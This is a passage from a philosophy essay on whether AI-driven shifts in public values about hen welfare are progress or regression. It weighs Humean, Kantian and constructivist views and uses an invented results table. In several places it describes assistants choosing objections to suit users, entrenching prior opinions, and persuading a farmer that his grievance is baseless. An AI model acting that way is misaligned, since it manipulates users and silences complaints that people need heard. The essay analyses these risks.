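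Strong counter-arguments test whether people still hold a value after hearing the best case against it. People on the framing route could hear from a farmer who says that hens in open barns sometimes peck one another to death, and from a mother for whom eggs are the cheapest good food she can buy. Hearing more claims for one side can persuade people, so both sides would need to make roughly the same number. Otherwise, the result would mostly show which side had said more. The test would also fail if an assistant picked objections to suit each user.

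The procedural constructivist has to use this remedy, because farmers and poor families are among the people affected. A Humean can use it to find out what someone's values support, since the mother's argument may appeal to something the listener already cares about. But the Humean can't say that everyone ought to listen, because some people may not care whether their values would survive. For a Kantian, the debate tests people's understanding of a principle, and losing the debate wouldn't make the principle false.

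A third possibility is to let people live for a while without the influence and see what they still value. This would show what sustains a value, but not whether the value is correct. People forget facts, and someone who stops hearing about cages may care less about hens only because she has stopped thinking about them. She also wouldn't be free of influence during the pause, since egg producers would keep advertising.

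This remedy is the hardest for a Humean to justify. She has no general reason to rank the values people have during a pause above those they have at other times. She can justify the remedy only for people who want values that don't depend on an assistant, though many people probably do. A Kantian who prizes self-government can justify it more easily, as can a proceduralist whose rules forbid any one participant to control what the others hear. Both would have to treat the egg producers' advertising the same way if it became powerful enough.

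An experiment could combine a pause in AI use with accurate facts. Suppose researchers randomly assign each person one of four kinds of assistant for a year, then ask them to stop using it for six months. The invented figures below are the weights each group gives a hen's suffering.

| Assistant | After a year of use | After six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and framing | 0.50 | 0.42 |
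| Facts only | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Framing only | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

These results would do much to settle the verdicts the Humean left undetermined. Accurate facts alone produce most of the change, and most of it lasts, so the old values of people like these probably supported a weight of around 0.4. The rest of the rise to 0.5 would still need explaining. If the framing-only group had kept its weight of 0.30, that would prove much less, because a habit of feeling can outlast its cause. Some doubt would remain about the facts group too, because a farm worker's testimony may soften people as well as inform them, and random assignment can't separate the two effects within a single story.

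### When a shift damages later inquiry

A procedural constructivist can call a shift in values a regression without deciding how much hens matter. If the correct values are those that good inquiry leads to, a change that makes people worse at inquiry is a loss by the constructivist's own standard, much as blocked learning is for Jaeggi. This would hold even if the public happened to be right about hens. This objection doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because it concerns how the change affects people's future judgments, not where the new value came from.

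To recognise damage to people's ability to inquire, the constructivist can check whether new evidence still moves them as much as it should. This is a better sign than growing agreement, since people also agreed more after they stopped believing in witches, and that did not harm their ability to inquire. Suppose the public believes that open barns are best for hens, and careful research then finds that the birds suffer less in small, well-equipped enclosures. If the old belief and the new finding deserve equal weight, opinion should move halfway towards the finding. But if feedback has doubled people's confidence in the old belief ten times without adding any evidence, the old belief counts for 1,024 times as much as the finding, and opinion moves only about a tenth of one per cent of the way.

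Researchers can look for this without settling any moral question. The simulation in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* ends by adding a new piece of evidence and measuring the response. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a test based on an idea close to Hanson's point about ideal learners. If a model's starting opinion predicts which way that opinion will move as it reasons, the model is entrenching what it already believed. This was widespread in the models tested, and more pronounced on value-laden questions from an online debating forum than on questions about future events. An assistant that does this may pass over the objections its users most need to hear.

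The feedback could also prevent the complaints that Kitcher's method starts from. A farmer who feels that the ban has treated him unfairly might first ask his AI assistant, which has learned from a public that supports the ban. If it tactfully explains why he has no real grievance, and he believes it, nobody else will know he had a complaint. If a thousand farmers each had this conversation alone, their silence would look like consent.

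AI can also make people better at inquiry. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI moderately raised scores for intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The gain was just as large two weeks later. If the assistants on the feedback route had this effect and also sought out objections, the procedural constructivist would have no reason to call the shift a regression, even if it had begun by accident.

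The constructivist's verdict does rely on the value of open inquiry, and someone who prizes settled conviction will think nothing has been lost. She can't answer him from the procedure alone, for the same reason that Anderson can't use her own method to prove that everyone deserves an equal hearing. She can say more to people who want to know when they are mistaken, because the loop has harmed them by their own values. A Humean can accept her verdict for these people.

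The verdict also leaves her unable to say whether the hens' gain outweighs the damage, because her only standard for the treatment of hens comes from the inquiry that the loop has impaired. She can recommend repairing the inquiry first. Developers could stop training assistants on opinions they helped to form, and farmers, vets and critics of the ban could get a proper hearing. If people then re-examined the evidence and kept the ban, she could call it progress from that point on.
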